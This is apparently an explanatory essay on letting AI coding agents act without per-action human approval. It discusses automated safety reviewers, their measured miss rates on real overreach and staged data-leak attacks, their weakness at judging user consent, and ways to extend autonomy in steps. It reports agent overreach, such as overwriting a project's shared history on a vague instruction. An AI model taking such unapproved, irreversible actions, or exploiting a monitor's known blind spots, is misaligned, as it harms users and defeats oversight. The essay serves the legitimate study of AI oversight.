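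Other developers have made similar changes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has made an automated reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines. It explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer method by itself, and users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats. OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, also has an automatic review mode. Programming may be a special case, because people can test code before relying on it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort, which may slow the same change in those fields.

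Under the definitions used here, these products have no human in the loop for most actions. Users who watch the work are on the loop, and those who leave it running unattended are out of the loop.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic describes the check in its account of how it built auto mode. The check is a language model with written rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending secrets elsewhere or changing shared systems. The assistant can read and search files, and edit files inside the current project, without going through the check. Most other actions are checked, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

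It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
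| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the check much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block 850, while the two together would block about 40. Adding the second stage also raises the share of real overreach that gets through from about one case in fifteen to one in six.

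The 17 percent figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly have been from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since changed the check. In later tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 7 percent of staged attacks, down from 12 percent. Those attacks differ too much from the original 52 cases to show how much the check has improved at catching ordinary overreach.

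The check receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents a persuasive but mistaken argument from the assistant from influencing the check. It also keeps out hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages, which a separate filter looks for. However, it leaves the check without some useful facts. If the assistant asks to delete a file the user never mentioned, the check may be unable to distinguish a name found through a careful search from a guess.

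In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. When one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits, so judging consent remains a weak point.

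An automated check can also fail in the same way everywhere it is used. One engineer may misread a deletion that her colleague would question, but thousands of companies using the same check share its blind spots. An attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly.

Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and its later announcement again advises reviewing them in person. Anthropic originally intended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and accepted that someone who reviewed every action carefully might be worse off with it. Making it the default extends it to careful reviewers unless they change the setting.

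### When autonomy is the better design

One good reason to let a system act by itself is that no person could respond in time. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft is an example. A pilot who has passed out in a tight turn can't react to a warning, and a conscious one may have only a second or two. The system acts only when a crash is imminent. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. This is the only manoeuvre it can make, and almost every pilot would want it to do so in that situation.

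The full disk is a weaker case. There may be no time to consult anyone at four in the morning, but the assistant could see the evening before that the disk would fill up overnight. A company should not count a shortage of time as a reason for autonomy if its own system caused the shortage by asking late.

Autonomy also makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, as when an assistant moves old backups to another disk. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, so an assistant that asked for approval only before those would rarely interrupt the user. But at that rate, a million calls would contain 8,000 such actions, possibly including permanent deletions.

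The hardest condition to establish is that the system makes better decisions than the person who would review them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

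If these results hold in practice, a doctor who often overrules the system could make its diagnoses worse. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of experiments and found that when AI was better than people at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. But simulated cases can't show what happens when software treats real patients without a doctor. These figures also compare the system with doctors making their own diagnoses, which is a different job from checking a diagnosis for errors. Patients must still agree to treatment, however accurate the system is.

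A company that wants to rely on this condition should compare the assistant with its own reviewers on the same decisions, giving each the information they would normally have. An assistant might be better than an engineer at finding duplicate files but not know that the accountants will need the file orders-0304 in April. Its skill at finding duplicates would not justify letting it delete that file.

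### What people do instead

As assistants take over individual actions, people spend more of their effort deciding what the work should achieve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model estimated that users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average.

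Knowledge of the work still mattered. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and each from an expert to about twelve. The model could verify success, for instance because tests passed, in 15 percent of sessions with novices and 28 to 33 percent of sessions with users of intermediate skill or better. These comparisons are between different people, so they don't prove that expertise caused the difference, but they give little reason to think that users who stop approving actions can do without understanding the job.

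In the full-disk example, the engineer's new role would start with setting rules before the night shift. She might allow the assistant to move any backup with a verified copy, forbid permanent deletion, and require it to wake her if the disk was still nearly full. Ordinary software should enforce as many of these rules as possible. Claude Code lets an organisation add rules that its check will never override, even if a user asks.

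In the morning, she would compare the report with the disk and look for patterns, such as files that colleagues keep having to restore. She would also be responsible for the policy. If the assistant moved the wrong file while staying within the limits she set, the company should ask why she thought those limits were safe, who had approved them and what evidence they had. Blaming her for that particular file would make little sense, because she never decided to move it.

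Supervising agents can be tiring too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Reviewing code they had not written and tracking changes across files were among the hardest. Users may still need to pay attention even when a company removes approval prompts.

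### The case against, and autonomy in steps

The main objection to these changes is that people lose the chance to consent to particular acts. An engineer who approves a policy accepts a kind of action, and may not foresee every case it covers. With an automated check, a model also has to judge whether her words cover the case, and Anthropic's check failed most often at this judgment. Many users will not have chosen the policy, because Anthropic notified people who had never set a default and then started their new sessions in auto mode.

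Defenders can rightly reply that a click on an unread prompt is not meaningful consent either, but this is a reason to ask fewer and better questions. Someone who approves nearly everything by reflex may still want to decide whether to erase a database. Developers seem to want this mix of autonomy and checks. In the same survey, 65 percent wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In more than half of the answers about what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, developers wanted clear limits, visible actions or reversible changes.

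Competition is also a poor justification. A company may have to match its rivals' speed to survive, but that doesn't make the faster design safe for its customers. Bengio and colleagues compare the race to build more autonomous AI to other contests where each side takes risks that leave everyone worse off, and argue that only international coordination can end it. On a smaller scale, a regulator could require human approval for certain actions, so that no company would lose business by asking.

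Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on reviewers supports this position for routine actions, but not for rare, irreversible ones. Anthropic prefers to test whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, but that test needs evidence too. For example, a user who is able to stop a deletion can't intervene without a way of knowing that it is about to happen.

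The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, proposes giving AI systems autonomy step by step, as they prove reliable. A company could start by letting its assistant only recommend which files to delete. If the recommendations were sound, the company could let the assistant move files without asking, and later delete files that have verified copies. Each step would cover one kind of action, and the company could reverse any step.

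Earning autonomy this way takes more evidence than people tend to expect. If an assistant has made 40 correct recommendations in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out an error rate above one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 correct recommendations in a row, and future cases would have to resemble past ones. Somebody must also verify that the recommendations were correct, because people may have approved them without checking.

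That last problem affects assistants that adjust their own autonomy. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes a coding agent that learns from an engineer's responses when to ask and when to proceed, with stricter control over some files and actions than others. This could remove many needless questions. But an agent that treats every quick approval as a sign of trust would ask a tired engineer less and less, just when she was least likely to notice a mistake. The company should therefore base each extension of autonomy on checked results or planted errors, and test the assistant again whenever its developer replaces the model, because the old record is for a different system.
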